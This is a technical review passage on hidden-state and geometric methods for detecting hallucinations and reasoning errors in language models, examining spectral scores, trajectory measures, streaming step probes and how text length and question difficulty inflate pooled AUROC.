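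On FAVA, D-Score also beat perplexity and two entropy scores, the best of which reached an AUROC of 0.569. However, the paper reports the same AUROCs for these three baselines on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical values, so the comparison is unreliable for at least one of them.

Raimondi and colleagues also asked each model directly whether a text contained a hallucination. When they excluded the hallucinated texts that Llama-3-8B had failed to flag, D-Score's AUROC rose to 0.725. This fits their view that the score responds to errors the model can recognise, but asking the model directly had already identified the remaining hallucinated texts.

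### Wider or narrower?

In *D²HScore*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the opposite pattern. They measure how far each token's hidden state is from the answer's average, then average over tokens and layers. On school mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, wrong answers had a lower spread than right ones, and spread separated the two with an AUROC of 0.74. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) uses a centred version of the hidden score and also treats high values as a sign of reliability.

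Ding and colleagues combine spread with movement across layers in a single score. On the mathematics problems, this score had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.74 in four models, but it beat the best baseline by less than 0.01 in three of them.

The measures differ in ways that could reverse a result. The D-Score ignores the length of the vectors, while the distances of Ding and colleagues grow with it. Unless the average state is subtracted, a component shared by all tokens produces one dominant eigenvalue and can hide the remaining variation. The type of answer also matters, since a worked solution has more varied content than a one-sentence answer whether or not it is correct. As with Chain-of-Embedding, researchers therefore need labelled answers to determine whether a wider or narrower spread signals an error.

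Some papers measure how widely many answers spread, rather than the tokens within one answer. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) reduced each answer to one vector per layer and found that the effective rank of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers was 2.0 to 2.2 times that of its right answers. When they took one right and one wrong answer from each question, the ratio fell to between 1.5 and 1.6, so part of the original difference came from the questions. Wrong answers evidently vary more among themselves than right ones, but these ratios don't measure how widely the tokens within a single wrong answer spread.

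### What the scores respond to

In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested the hidden score, matrix entropy and the attention score on replies with known faults. The attention score is higher when tokens attend more strongly to themselves. Each question was about the product of two numbers from 40 to 59, the year of a historical event, or the number of times a word appears in a list. Each correct reply followed a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438."

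The researchers changed the number to create factual errors, fed each question and reply to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and recorded its hidden states. The table shows the AUROC for the largest errors, which were 100 to 999 in multiplication, 21 to 50 years in history and 3 in counting.

| Questions | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
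| History | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| All three mixed | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The hidden score works well for multiplication, modestly for history and hardly at all for counting. Its performance averages 0.71 across the three domains but drops to 0.57 on the mixture. The average already includes the weak result on counting, so that result doesn't fully explain the drop. Much of the drop occurs because typical scores differ more between domains than between right and wrong replies.

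For example, suppose right answers in three domains score 10, 14 and 18, and wrong answers score 11, 15 and 19. Within each domain, the wrong answer scores higher, so the AUROC is 1. When the domains are pooled, the wrong answer scores higher in only six of the nine pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC falls to 0.67. A single threshold would also mostly separate the domains rather than the right answers from the wrong ones.

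The best layer also differed by domain. It was layer 30 or 31 of the model's 32 for large errors in multiplication, but between 14 and 16 for most of the results on history and counting. Yeats and colleagues report the highest AUROC over all layers on the test data, so every figure in the table benefits from choosing the layer after seeing the test results.

They also introduced faults other than wrong numbers. The examples below are adapted from a presentation by Yeats and colleagues. The AUROCs are for the most severe version of each fault, with all three domains mixed.

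| Fault | Example | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | "The answer to 'What is 4 × 3?' is not 12" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Irrelevance | The same reply to a question about a battle, with the answer 12 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherence | Four replies in a row, giving 15, 9, 11 and 12 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Incompleteness | The reply stops about 70% of the way through | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

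An AUROC of 0.03 means the hidden score almost always ranks the incoherent reply as sounder than the correct one. Reversing the score would catch incoherence but miss factual errors, so no single threshold can catch both. A monitor that flags high hidden scores as errors could miss a looping model, whose output is even more repetitive.

Yeats and colleagues conclude that different scores detect different kinds of hallucination, but reply length may explain much of the contrast. The incoherent replies are the longest, and the incomplete ones are the shortest. Repeated tokens lie close to earlier ones and so lower the hidden score, while the largest possible matrix entropy, $\ln m$, grows with the number of tokens. Both effects are consistent with the table. Separating coherence from length would require comparing repeated replies with coherent ones of the same length.

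The synthetic templates are a broader limitation. Llama did not write these replies, and a wrong product in a fixed sentence may be a token to which it gives a low probability. When a model produces its own error, the false answer may have been the most probable one. Yeats and colleagues argue that hidden states from the templates are a reasonable substitute for those of natural hallucinations. The study also has no perplexity baseline, which could show whether the geometry adds information beyond the probability of the number.

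### Comparing an answer with altered copies

To remove the differences between domains, Yeats and colleagues compare each reply with altered copies of itself. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, run the six altered replies through the model and compute

$$f^*=\frac{f-\mu}{s},$$

where $f$ is the score of the original reply, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the six altered replies' scores. If the original number is right, all six alternatives are wrong and should score higher. If it is wrong, it should not stand out from them in this way.

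Suppose a right answer has a hidden score of 10 and its altered copies score 11, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 12. Their mean is 11.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the answer's normalised score is −3. A wrong answer scoring 11.5 would get 0 when compared with the same six scores. In another domain where every score is 4 points higher, the normalised scores would still be −3 and 0.

On the smallest factual errors in the mixed set, this raised the hidden score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96, matrix entropy's from 0.55 to 0.96, and the attention score's from 0.55 to 0.89. So the hidden score does contain information about these errors, but differences between domains obscure it.

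The method takes more work than using the raw scores. It requires finding the exact words that state the answer, and Yeats and colleagues suggest using a second language model for this. It also needs alternatives of the right kind, which are easy to generate for a number but harder for a biography or a legal argument. Each claim requires six extra passes through the model, although a system can run them in parallel.

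The test also favoured this normalisation. The smallest counting errors were always off by one, so the right answer was always among the six alternatives. In ordinary use, a wrong answer may be far from the right one, and every alternative may be wrong too. The method also separated larger errors well from correct replies, so it doesn't depend entirely on having the right answer among the alternatives. Once a system has generated alternatives, it could also compare the probabilities the model gives them, and Yeats and colleagues did not test whether the hidden score does better than that.

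### How much of the signal is text length?

*Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues, 2026) examined how eight geometric measures relate to text length. The researchers computed the measures by running texts from eight language models through a partly overlapping set of six models, then checked whether the measures could distinguish the eight models' texts. Those eight models differed in how much they wrote. On abstracts they wrote from a title, two measures had rank correlations above 0.7 with text length: the Schatten norm, which reflects the overall size of the singular values, and MOM, an estimate of intrinsic dimension.

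When the researchers subtracted the part of each measure that a straight-line fit on length could predict, these two lost most of their ability to distinguish authors. For effective rank, the share of variance associated with the author fell only from 18% to 16%. This suggests that scores based on the relative sizes of eigenvalues can measure more than length. However, average lengths in this study varied by less than a factor of two, while the incoherent replies in the study by Yeats and colleagues were up to four times as long as the correct ones.

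The measuring model mattered even more. On human-written texts, differences between three models accounted for 88% to 97% of the variance, so a threshold fitted to one model is unlikely to work on another. After removing the effect of length, Yusupov and colleagues found no measure that consistently tracked established measures of text quality. The clearest association was between intrinsic dimension and vocabulary variety, at about 0.54. They did not test hallucination detection, so their results show what could confound a detector, but not how much of any detector's accuracy is spurious.

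Length can be a strong predictor of hallucination, since a longer answer has more places for an error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) divided the answers in a dataset called RT, apparently RAGTruth, into five groups by length. For one model, the hallucination rate was 27% in the shortest group and 85% in the longest. If the rate rises evenly across the groups, ranking answers only by length group gives an AUROC of about 0.74, higher than D-Score reached on the RAGTruth summaries. Within the groups, length barely predicted hallucination, with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57.

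This doesn't prove that D-Score works by measuring length, since the summaries may vary less in length than the full dataset. But a text of $m$ tokens can't have a D-Score above $m$, and Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that long or varied texts could score higher for reasons unrelated to truth. They recommend reporting results separately by length but have not yet done so. The same RT study found no recurring dependence on length among the uncertainty scores it tested, so length doesn't explain every detector's performance.

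### Following the spread over time

The scores so far do not depend on the order of the tokens' hidden states. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) takes some account of that order by recomputing the eigenvalues over a sliding window of recent tokens, with states from several layers joined. Each window yields 22 features, including the largest eigenvalues, the ratios between them and their entropy. A recurrent network trained on labelled answers then classifies the sequence of features, carrying information from one window to the next.

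Some features measure how far the eigenvalues are from those of pure noise. For large matrices of independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between $\sigma^2(1-\sqrt q)^2$ and $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt q)^2$, where $q$ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $q = 0.25$, the range is 0.25 to 2.25, so an eigenvalue of 5 would indicate structure. These limits are only a rough reference for hidden states, because attention makes the states of neighbouring tokens depend on each other.

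EigenTrack reached AUROCs of 0.842, 0.861 and 0.894 on Llama models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The best baseline for each reached 0.820, 0.831 and 0.871. Using only the three most informative features lowered EigenTrack's AUROC on the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.789.

The labels make these results hard to interpret. Ettori and colleagues gave the model a passage with either its original question or an unrelated one written by another model. They labelled answers to the original questions factual and answers to the unrelated ones hallucinated, and used a judge model to check consistency. The classifier could succeed by detecting that the question doesn't fit the passage. Ettori and colleagues interpret the sharp rise in AUROC within the first few tokens as early warning, but a mismatch between question and passage is present before the answer begins.

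*HD-NDEs* (2025) models the token trajectory with neural differential equations, in which a small trained network determines how a summary $z$ changes over time. In the version that follows the hidden states most directly, a simple discrete approximation is

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+F(z_t)\,(y_{t+1}-y_t),$$

where $y_t$ is a compressed hidden state and $F$ is the trained network. The summary changes whenever the trajectory moves, and a classifier reads it to estimate whether the statement is false. The aim is to catch errors in the middle of a statement that may leave little trace in the hidden state of its last token.

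The table compares this version with the best of three probes on Vicuna-13B. The first four sets contain single statements, and the others contain questions with answers.

| Test set | Best probe | Differential equation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 0.698 | 0.798 |
| Scientific facts | 0.707 | 0.767 |
| Cities | 0.669 | 0.801 |
| Inventions | 0.712 | 0.812 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.889 | 0.892 |
| TriviaQA | 0.850 | 0.863 |
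| HaluEval | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| Natural Questions | 0.932 | 0.936 |

The gains are large on statements and small on questions. For the statements, GPT-4o reversed the meaning with minimal edits, such as changing "orbits" to "doesn't orbit". For the questions, the researchers chose pairs of right and wrong answers whose wording differed as much as possible, which ordinary probes already separated well.

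If many of the false statements contain an added negation, a classifier that reads every token could rely on the negation rather than on whether the claim is true. That shortcut would also work on new subjects. In a transfer test, the same method scored 0.801 on inventions after training on the other three subjects, compared with 0.694 for the best probe. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary recurrent network trained on the same states, so the gain may come from reading all the tokens rather than from the differential equations.

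Sharma and colleagues tested more directly whether token order helps. Their main detector ignores order and summarises each answer by the highest values and other statistics of its hidden states. Dividing the answer into consecutive blocks and keeping them in order never improved the pooled AUROC by more than 0.0037 across four combinations of model and dataset, though it used up to eight times as many features. The answers had at most 64 tokens, so order may still matter in long chains of reasoning.

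## Movement through a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often producing thousands of tokens. Over a sequence that long, the hidden state can progress steadily, wander or double back. Several studies find that its path differs between right and wrong answers, but they seem to disagree about which involves more movement.

### Net, cumulative and aligned change

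Vilas and colleagues cut a reasoning trace, the text a model writes between the question and its answer, into $N$ segments of 500 tokens. They average the hidden states within each segment. At one layer, let $x_n$ be the average for segment $n$, $v_n = x_n - x_{n-1}$ the step between neighbouring segments, and $u = x_N - x_1$ the displacement from the first segment to the last. The three scores for that layer are

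$$\text{net}=\frac{\|u\|}{N},\qquad \text{cumulative}=\sum_{n=2}^{N}\|v_n\|,\qquad \text{aligned}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\frac{v_n\cdot u}{\|v_n\|\,\|u\|},$$

and a trace's final scores are the averages over all layers. Net change measures how far the trace gets per segment, and cumulative change is its path length. Aligned change is 1 if every step points in the direction of the overall displacement and near 0 if most steps go sideways. When all steps are equally long, it equals the displacement divided by the path length, which is the inverse of the length-to-chord ratio.

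The researchers used three reasoning models to generate five traces each per question for 198 graduate-level science questions, the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, and 180 problems about finding the shortest route through 6 to 13 points. Traces that ended in a wrong answer had a larger cumulative change but a smaller net and aligned change, so they took longer, less direct paths.

Across the nine combinations of model and question set, the AUROC averaged 0.71 for net change, 0.74 for cumulative change and 0.73 for aligned change. Individual results ranged from 0.625 to 0.947. Two scores for movement across layers averaged 0.58 and 0.67, and entropy at the answer token averaged 0.44. The entropy average is too low because high entropy was scored as a sign of a right answer. With the scoring reversed, entropy averages only 0.56, but it reaches 0.770 for Phi-4 Reasoning-Plus on the science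 questions, higher than any of the three trajectory scores for that combination.

### Wandering or length?

All three scores depend on the length of the trace. The table compares two invented traces. In both, every step has length 2 and is perpendicular to all the others.

| Trace | Segments | Displacement | Net change | Cumulative change | Aligned change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 8 | 0.50 |
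| Long | 17 | 8 | 0.47 | 32 | 0.25 |

The long trace differs from the short one in the same three ways that the wrong answers differed from the right ones. If wrong traces are just longer, the scores could separate them from right traces even when the model moves no less directly. Vilas and colleagues divide net change by the number of segments to control for length, but in this example that overcorrects, because net change only doubles while the number of segments more than triples.

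They argue that trace length is an unreliable signal because choosing the shortest of five traces was on average 1.4 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote. But that test compares traces for the same question, whereas their AUROCs pool traces from all questions, and they report no AUROC for length alone.

A check at a fixed point in the trace is more informative. After 4,000 tokens, net or cumulative change already gave an AUROC above 0.6 on each question set. Most traces were still running at that point and so had the same number of segments. Length therefore can't explain much of this result, though question difficulty could.

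### Choosing among several traces

Vilas and colleagues also used the scores to save computation. Their system generates traces one at a time and accepts the first whose score passes a threshold. If none of five traces passes, it takes a majority vote. Compared with always generating five traces and voting, the system used 48% fewer tokens on average and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

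Most of the gain in accuracy came from AIME 2025, the smallest question set. Averaged over models and scores, accuracy rose by 5.6 points on AIME, 1.6 on the route problems and 0.2 on the science questions. The AIME comparison also seems to use different problems for the two methods. The majority-vote accuracies correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, while those for trajectory selection come from test splits that contain 70% of the problems. The study also lacks a simple baseline for the token savings, because it doesn't report the accuracy of answering from a single trace, which would save about 80% of the tokens.

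In a separate experiment, the model started five traces for each question and paused each one after 2,000 tokens. A small trained classifier then used net and cumulative change to pick one trace to finish. Because the five traces shared a question and a length, neither difficulty nor length could guide the choice. The chosen trace was more accurate than a vote among five completed traces in seven of the nine combinations, with differences from −1.3 to +6.7 points, and the method used 61% fewer tokens. The largest gain amounts to two AIME problems, but the pattern suggests that early movement carries some information about the attempt itself.

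### Larger movement in correct traces

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report what looks like the opposite result. In reasoning models, they found more movement in correct traces than in wrong ones. Their score, StALT, compares neighbouring tokens rather than 500-token averages. For token $t$ at layer $\ell$, let $T_{t,\ell}$ be the distance from the previous token's hidden state at the same layer, and $D_{t,\ell}$ the distance from the same token's hidden state one layer below. For a trace of $m$ tokens,

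$$\text{StALT}=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m}\sum_{\ell}w_{t,\ell}\,T_{t,\ell},\qquad w_{t,\ell}=\frac{e^{D_{t,\ell}}}{\sum_k e^{D_{t,k}}}.$$

The weights favour the layers that change a token's state most. Because exponentials magnify differences, nearly all the weight can fall on one layer. If two layers move the state by distances of 50 and 60, for example, their weights are 0.00005 and 0.99995. Furuya and Tanimura got almost identical results in every setting they tested when they put all the weight on the layer with the largest change.

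The two findings are compatible because cumulative change is a total and StALT is an average per token. If a correct trace takes 4 steps of length 3 and a wrong trace takes 10 steps of length 2, the correct trace has the larger average step but the smaller total, 12 compared with 20. The two scores also measure movement at different scales, since averaging over 500 tokens removes most of the movement between neighbouring tokens.

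Both studies compute these two scores from raw distances, so layers with long vectors can dominate them. Both studies also use Qwen3 models and the graduate-level science questions, but neither computes both scores on the same traces, so it is unclear how movement between tokens relates to movement between segments.

Trace length could explain much of both results. The table compares StALT with a token-count score that ranks shorter traces as more likely to be correct. It averages AUROCs separately over three Qwen3 models and over two other reasoning models, SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b.

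| Question set | Qwen3, StALT | Qwen3, token count | Others, StALT | Others, token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Exam questions, STEM (MMLU-Pro) | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Exam questions, non-STEM (MMLU-Pro) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

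StALT predicts correctness about as well as token count in the Qwen3 models, and less well in the others. In Qwen3, it is weaker on the non-STEM questions, which depend more on knowledge. Furuya and Tanimura take this as a sign that it tracks reasoning rather than recall, but token count is also weaker on those questions. They also compared MATH-500 traces of similar length from Qwen3-4B and found that StALT still predicted correctness, so the score isn't just a measure of length, at least in that model.

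They conclude that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement, not its direction, because a score that used only the cosine similarity of neighbouring tokens did much worse. For the Qwen3 models on school mathematics, that score had an AUROC between 0.16 and 0.19, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for StALT. But reversing the score turns an AUROC of 0.16 into 0.84, so direction alone separated these traces about as well as StALT did.

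StALT can also fall as a model improves. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on solutions to the test problems, its accuracy rose slightly while its StALT steadily declined. A monitor would probably need a new threshold after each round of training.

### Alike at first, different at the end

Early warning depends on when the paths separate. StALT computed on the first quarter of each trace had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.70 on MATH-500 across the five reasoning models, but during generation there is no way to know when a trace is a quarter finished.

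Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 8B to solve school mathematics problems in numbered steps. They recorded the hidden state just before each step marker and just before the marker that introduces the final answer. The table gives the average distances at the last layer for the instruction-tuned version.

| Movement | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
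|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

Correct and incorrect solutions start alike and separate late, when the correct ones move further. A classifier that used the movement from step 1 to step 2 had an average AUROC of 0.63 across layers, about the same as one that only counted steps (0.65). A classifier that used the end of the solution averaged 0.83 and reached 0.87 at its best layer.

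By then, the model has written its last step and has little left to do except state the answer. An alarm could hold back a wrong answer but would save almost no computation. Sun and colleagues used the classifier to flag 12.3% of the 1,319 test problems and had the model write another step for each. This corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions among them but made 14 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy by 0.9 percentage points overall.

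They argue that correctness is reflected in both the model's final state and how the model reaches it. Their averages over three random seeds don't support this. The single hidden state before the answer marker gave an AUROC of 0.859, and adding the last movement lowered it to 0.853. The classifier's performance also depended on the kind of problem and the layout of the solution. Its AUROC fell to 0.73 on MATH-500, and to 0.60 on school problems when the model could choose its own format.

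Sun and colleagues also pushed the hidden state back towards the average path of correct solutions whenever a solution strayed too far from it. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems (about 13 more correct answers out of 171) and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems (about 5 more out of 65), but barely changed on shorter ones. As with copying hidden states between runs, this experiment can't show that the shape of the path alone produced the gains.

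### Sensitivity to small changes

Paths that start close together and separate later are also typical of chaotic systems. In such a system, a small initial difference $\delta(0)$ grows roughly as

$$\|\delta(t)\|\approx\|\delta(0)\|\,e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. If $\lambda$ were 0.1 per token, a difference would grow about 148-fold in 50 tokens.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to a prompt's embeddings and compared the resulting token trajectories. The trajectories moved apart in sudden jumps but stayed within a bounded region. They also examined when a trajectory returns close to an earlier point, and estimated its correlation dimension, a measure of how a trajectory fills the space around it.

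These measures predict that a small change to the prompt, or even a rounding difference, can lead to a different trace. The new trace isn't necessarily wrong, since traces with different wording can reach the same answer. The Lyapunov exponent would be useful as an alarm only if it differed between right and wrong traces. Estimating it by this method also takes extra runs from altered prompts, so a monitor couldn't calculate it from the run in progress.

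### Locating the first wrong step

To locate the first error, a detector can score every step and report the first one whose score exceeds a threshold. Each correct step before the error can then trigger a false alarm. If each has an independent 2% chance of doing so, the detector has a 68% chance of reaching a first error at step 20 without a false alarm.

*Where Does Reasoning Break?* describes an error as a jump in transport cost, which is the cost of moving a step's features onto the cloud of features from correct steps. Optimal transport usually finds the lowest-cost way to turn one distribution into another. Here, one distribution is a single point, so the cost is the average squared distance from that point to the points in the cloud. If correct steps lie at 1, 2 and 3 and a new step lies at 5, the squared distances are 16, 9 and 4, and the cost is 9.67. This equals the squared distance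 to the cloud's mean, 9, plus the cloud's variance, 0.67. In this simple form, the cost ranks steps by their distance from the average correct step.

The method averages the hidden states within each step and projects the average onto 16 directions that separate first errors from correct steps. It uses these projections to compute each step's position, its movement since the previous step, the change in that movement, and whether the path keeps its direction. A small neural network, called the teacher, turns these features into a probability of error.

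The teacher can't be used on new text because it needs the correct labels for the trace it is scoring. Before the projection, it subtracts the average hidden state of that trace's correct steps. The paper treats the teacher's high AUROCs, between 0.910 and 0.985 on four datasets, as evidence that errors leave a geometric signal. But the subtraction alone can create a signal. If the 16 coordinates contained only random noise and a trace had four correct steps, subtracting the mean of those four would multiply their average squared length by 0.75 and that of the other steps by 1.25. Ranking steps by length would then give an AUROC of about 0.84, even though the states contained no information about errors.

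A second network, the student, learns from both the labels and the teacher's probabilities. It takes only raw hidden states as input, so it needs no labels once trained. It reads the trace in both directions, so it can run only once the trace is complete. ProcessBench and PRM800K, in the table below, contain mathematical solutions with labelled steps. The last column gives the student's AUROC on each dataset after training on the other three.

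| Test set | Linear probe, AUROC | Student, AUROC | Token entropy, first error found | Student, first error found | Student on unseen dataset, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.678 | 0.750 | 46.3% | 34.4% | 0.625 |
| PRM800K | 0.913 | 0.998 | 43.8% | 92.9% | 0.513 |
| HaluEval | 0.786 | 0.884 | 42.3% | 78.6% | 0.583 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.900 | 0.965 | 68.5% | 96.8% | 0.514 |

When trained and tested on the same datasets, the student ranks steps better than a linear probe. On ProcessBench, however, it locates the first error less often than token entropy does. On an unseen dataset, its AUROC falls close to chance in three of the four cases. Its success rate at locating first errors in PRM800K drops from 92.9% to 9.7%, which suggests it learned a pattern specific to that dataset rather than a general sign of error.

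The student also fails when trained on one model and tested on another. Its AUROC is about 0.94 on the same model but between 0.33 and 0.59 across Qwen, Llama and Mistral. This failure is less surprising than the one on new datasets, since the same coordinate can mean different things in different models. It is also less serious, because a deployed monitor will encounter new kinds of text even if the model stays the same. The teacher's AUROC stays above 0.90 across models, but it still receives the correct labels for every trace it scores.

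### Tracking errors as the model writes

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that can run while the model is still writing. The detector treats each sentence as a step and gives it two scores. The step score estimates whether the sentence introduces an error, and the prefix score estimates whether the reasoning so far depends on an error. If a model gets a date wrong and then calculates correctly from it, the calculation should get a low step score but a high prefix score. The prefix score should fall if the model later corrects the date.

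The researchers collected about 202,000 steps from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They told Claude 4.5 whether each final answer was right and had it label the steps. When the answer was wrong, Claude had to identify where the reasoning went wrong. The researchers discarded traces whose final prefix label did not match the correctness of the answer. Human reviewers agreed with more than 96% of the labels they checked. However, Claude labelled the steps with hindsight, so it may have marked an ambiguous step as wrong partly because of how the trace ended.

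Lu and colleagues represent a step by averaging the hidden states of its tokens, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first. They leave out earlier steps because a new sentence would barely affect an average over a long text. A probe on this average had AUROCs between 0.867 and 0.933 for step labels, compared with 0.810 to 0.904 for a probe on the average of all tokens so far. A second probe, which also receives the step score, had AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.880 for prefix labels.

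At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the Llama model's step probe detected only 31% to 34% of errors in the first third of a trace, compared with more than 80% in the last third. Yet its AUROC was higher in the first third, at about 0.89 compared with 0.82. The probe therefore ranked early steps well but scored most early errors below 0.5. A lower threshold for early steps would catch more of these errors but also cause more false alarms.

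At the end of the trace, the prefix score correctly classified 78% of Llama's answers as right or wrong. About 73% of the answers were wrong, so labelling every answer wrong would have been nearly as accurate. The score's AUROC at the end of the trace was 0.727 for Llama and 0.922 for a version of DeepSeek-R1, which was wrong about half the time.

In the examples that Lu and colleagues examined, the prefix score rose quickly after an error but fell only after several correct steps. They interpret this as a property of hallucination, but their training method encourages the same pattern. It adds the penalty

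$$\max(0,\,s-p)^2\,s^2,$$

where $s$ is the step score and $p$ is the prefix score. If $s$ is 0.9 and $p$ is 0.3, the penalty is 0.29, which pushes the prefix score up. If the model then corrects itself and the scores are reversed, the penalty is zero, so only the prefix labels push the score back down. A monitor that stops a run whenever the prefix score is high could therefore stop a model that has just corrected its own mistake.

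## Whether a score describes the attempt or the question

The most serious objection to early prediction from hidden states is that a detector can reach a high pooled AUROC even if its scores reflect only how hard each question is, and not how a particular attempt is going.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two coding tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose every attempt is scored by its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one, without using any data from the run. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. A pair earns one point if the failure has the higher score and half a point if the scores tie.

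| Failure from | Success from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90. Every pair within a task is a tie, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50. A monitor that used this score to stop runs would stop all ten attempts at the hard task, including the one that succeeds, and would miss the one failure on the easy task.

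### Splitting the pooled AUROC

Every pair of a failure and a success comes either from one question or from two. If question $u$ has $F_u$ failed and $S_u$ successful attempts, the share of pairs that come from one question is

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_u F_uS_u}{\left(\sum_u F_u\right)\left(\sum_u S_u\right)}.$$

The AUROC is an average over pairs, so it splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{between}}.$$

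In the example, $\lambda$ is 18/100 and the score orders 81 of the 82 pairs between tasks correctly, which gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that when a model attempts each question only once, as in the usual experiment, the pooled AUROC contains no comparison between attempts at the same question. Each question has either no failures or no successes, so every product $F_uS_u$ is zero and $\lambda = 0$. Even a high AUROC therefore can't by itself show that a detector distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. It doesn't rule this out either, since a detector that recognised failing attempts would also rank them correctly across questions.

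Collecting more attempts does not help if researchers still report only the pooled figure. With 500 questions and equal numbers of failures and successes on each, $\lambda$, the share of failure-success pairs that come from the same question, is 1/500. A detector that ordered every same-question pair correctly but ordered pairs from different questions at chance would have a pooled AUROC of 0.501.

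Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found this imbalance in real data from five reasoning models and three benchmarks. They measured certainty as the gap between the logits of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token, averaged over a response. This measure had an AUROC of 0.583 on same-question pairs and 0.801 on different-question pairs. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the different-question figure, because about 99% of the pairs were different-question pairs.

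### What the question alone predicts

When there is only one attempt per question, researchers can still compare a detector with a question-only baseline, a classifier that uses only what is known before the model starts writing. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) builds this baseline from the question's year, domain, length and keywords, and credits a hidden-state probe only with the accuracy it adds. The paper also describes how a probe can predict errors from the question alone. If a test mixes easy questions about the period covered by the training data with questions about later events, the probe can succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Adding obscure questions about the earlier period breaks the link between a question's date and the model's errors. A question's format can also be a strong hint, according to *Quantifying Genuine Awareness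 in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025), because models do better on some types, such as multiple choice, than on others.

A well-known early probe shows how much question difficulty can contribute to a score. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had models solve 750 easy and 750 hard competition problems once each, then trained a linear probe on the hidden states of the first few reasoning tokens. After four tokens, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the best baseline using entropy and length. David did not include a baseline that used only the question.

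Qwen3-8B, one of the models, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, a score based only on a problem's group would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe's score reflected more than the group, since David also reports AUROCs of 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones. But problems within a group still differ in difficulty, and $\lambda$ is zero in both groups because each problem was attempted only once.

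Bulut measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct, using 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. The score for each solution was the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was 0 or 1. Without using the text of the solution or the problem, the score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873. The same score reached 0.917 on graduate-level science questions that Llama-3.3-70B attempted 256 times each.

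Published hidden-state probes for reasoning have reported values between 0.79 and 0.95. They were tested on other datasets, with a different spread of difficulty, so the comparison shows only that difficulty could account for such results. The score also can't be used for a new question, because it requires graded attempts at that question.

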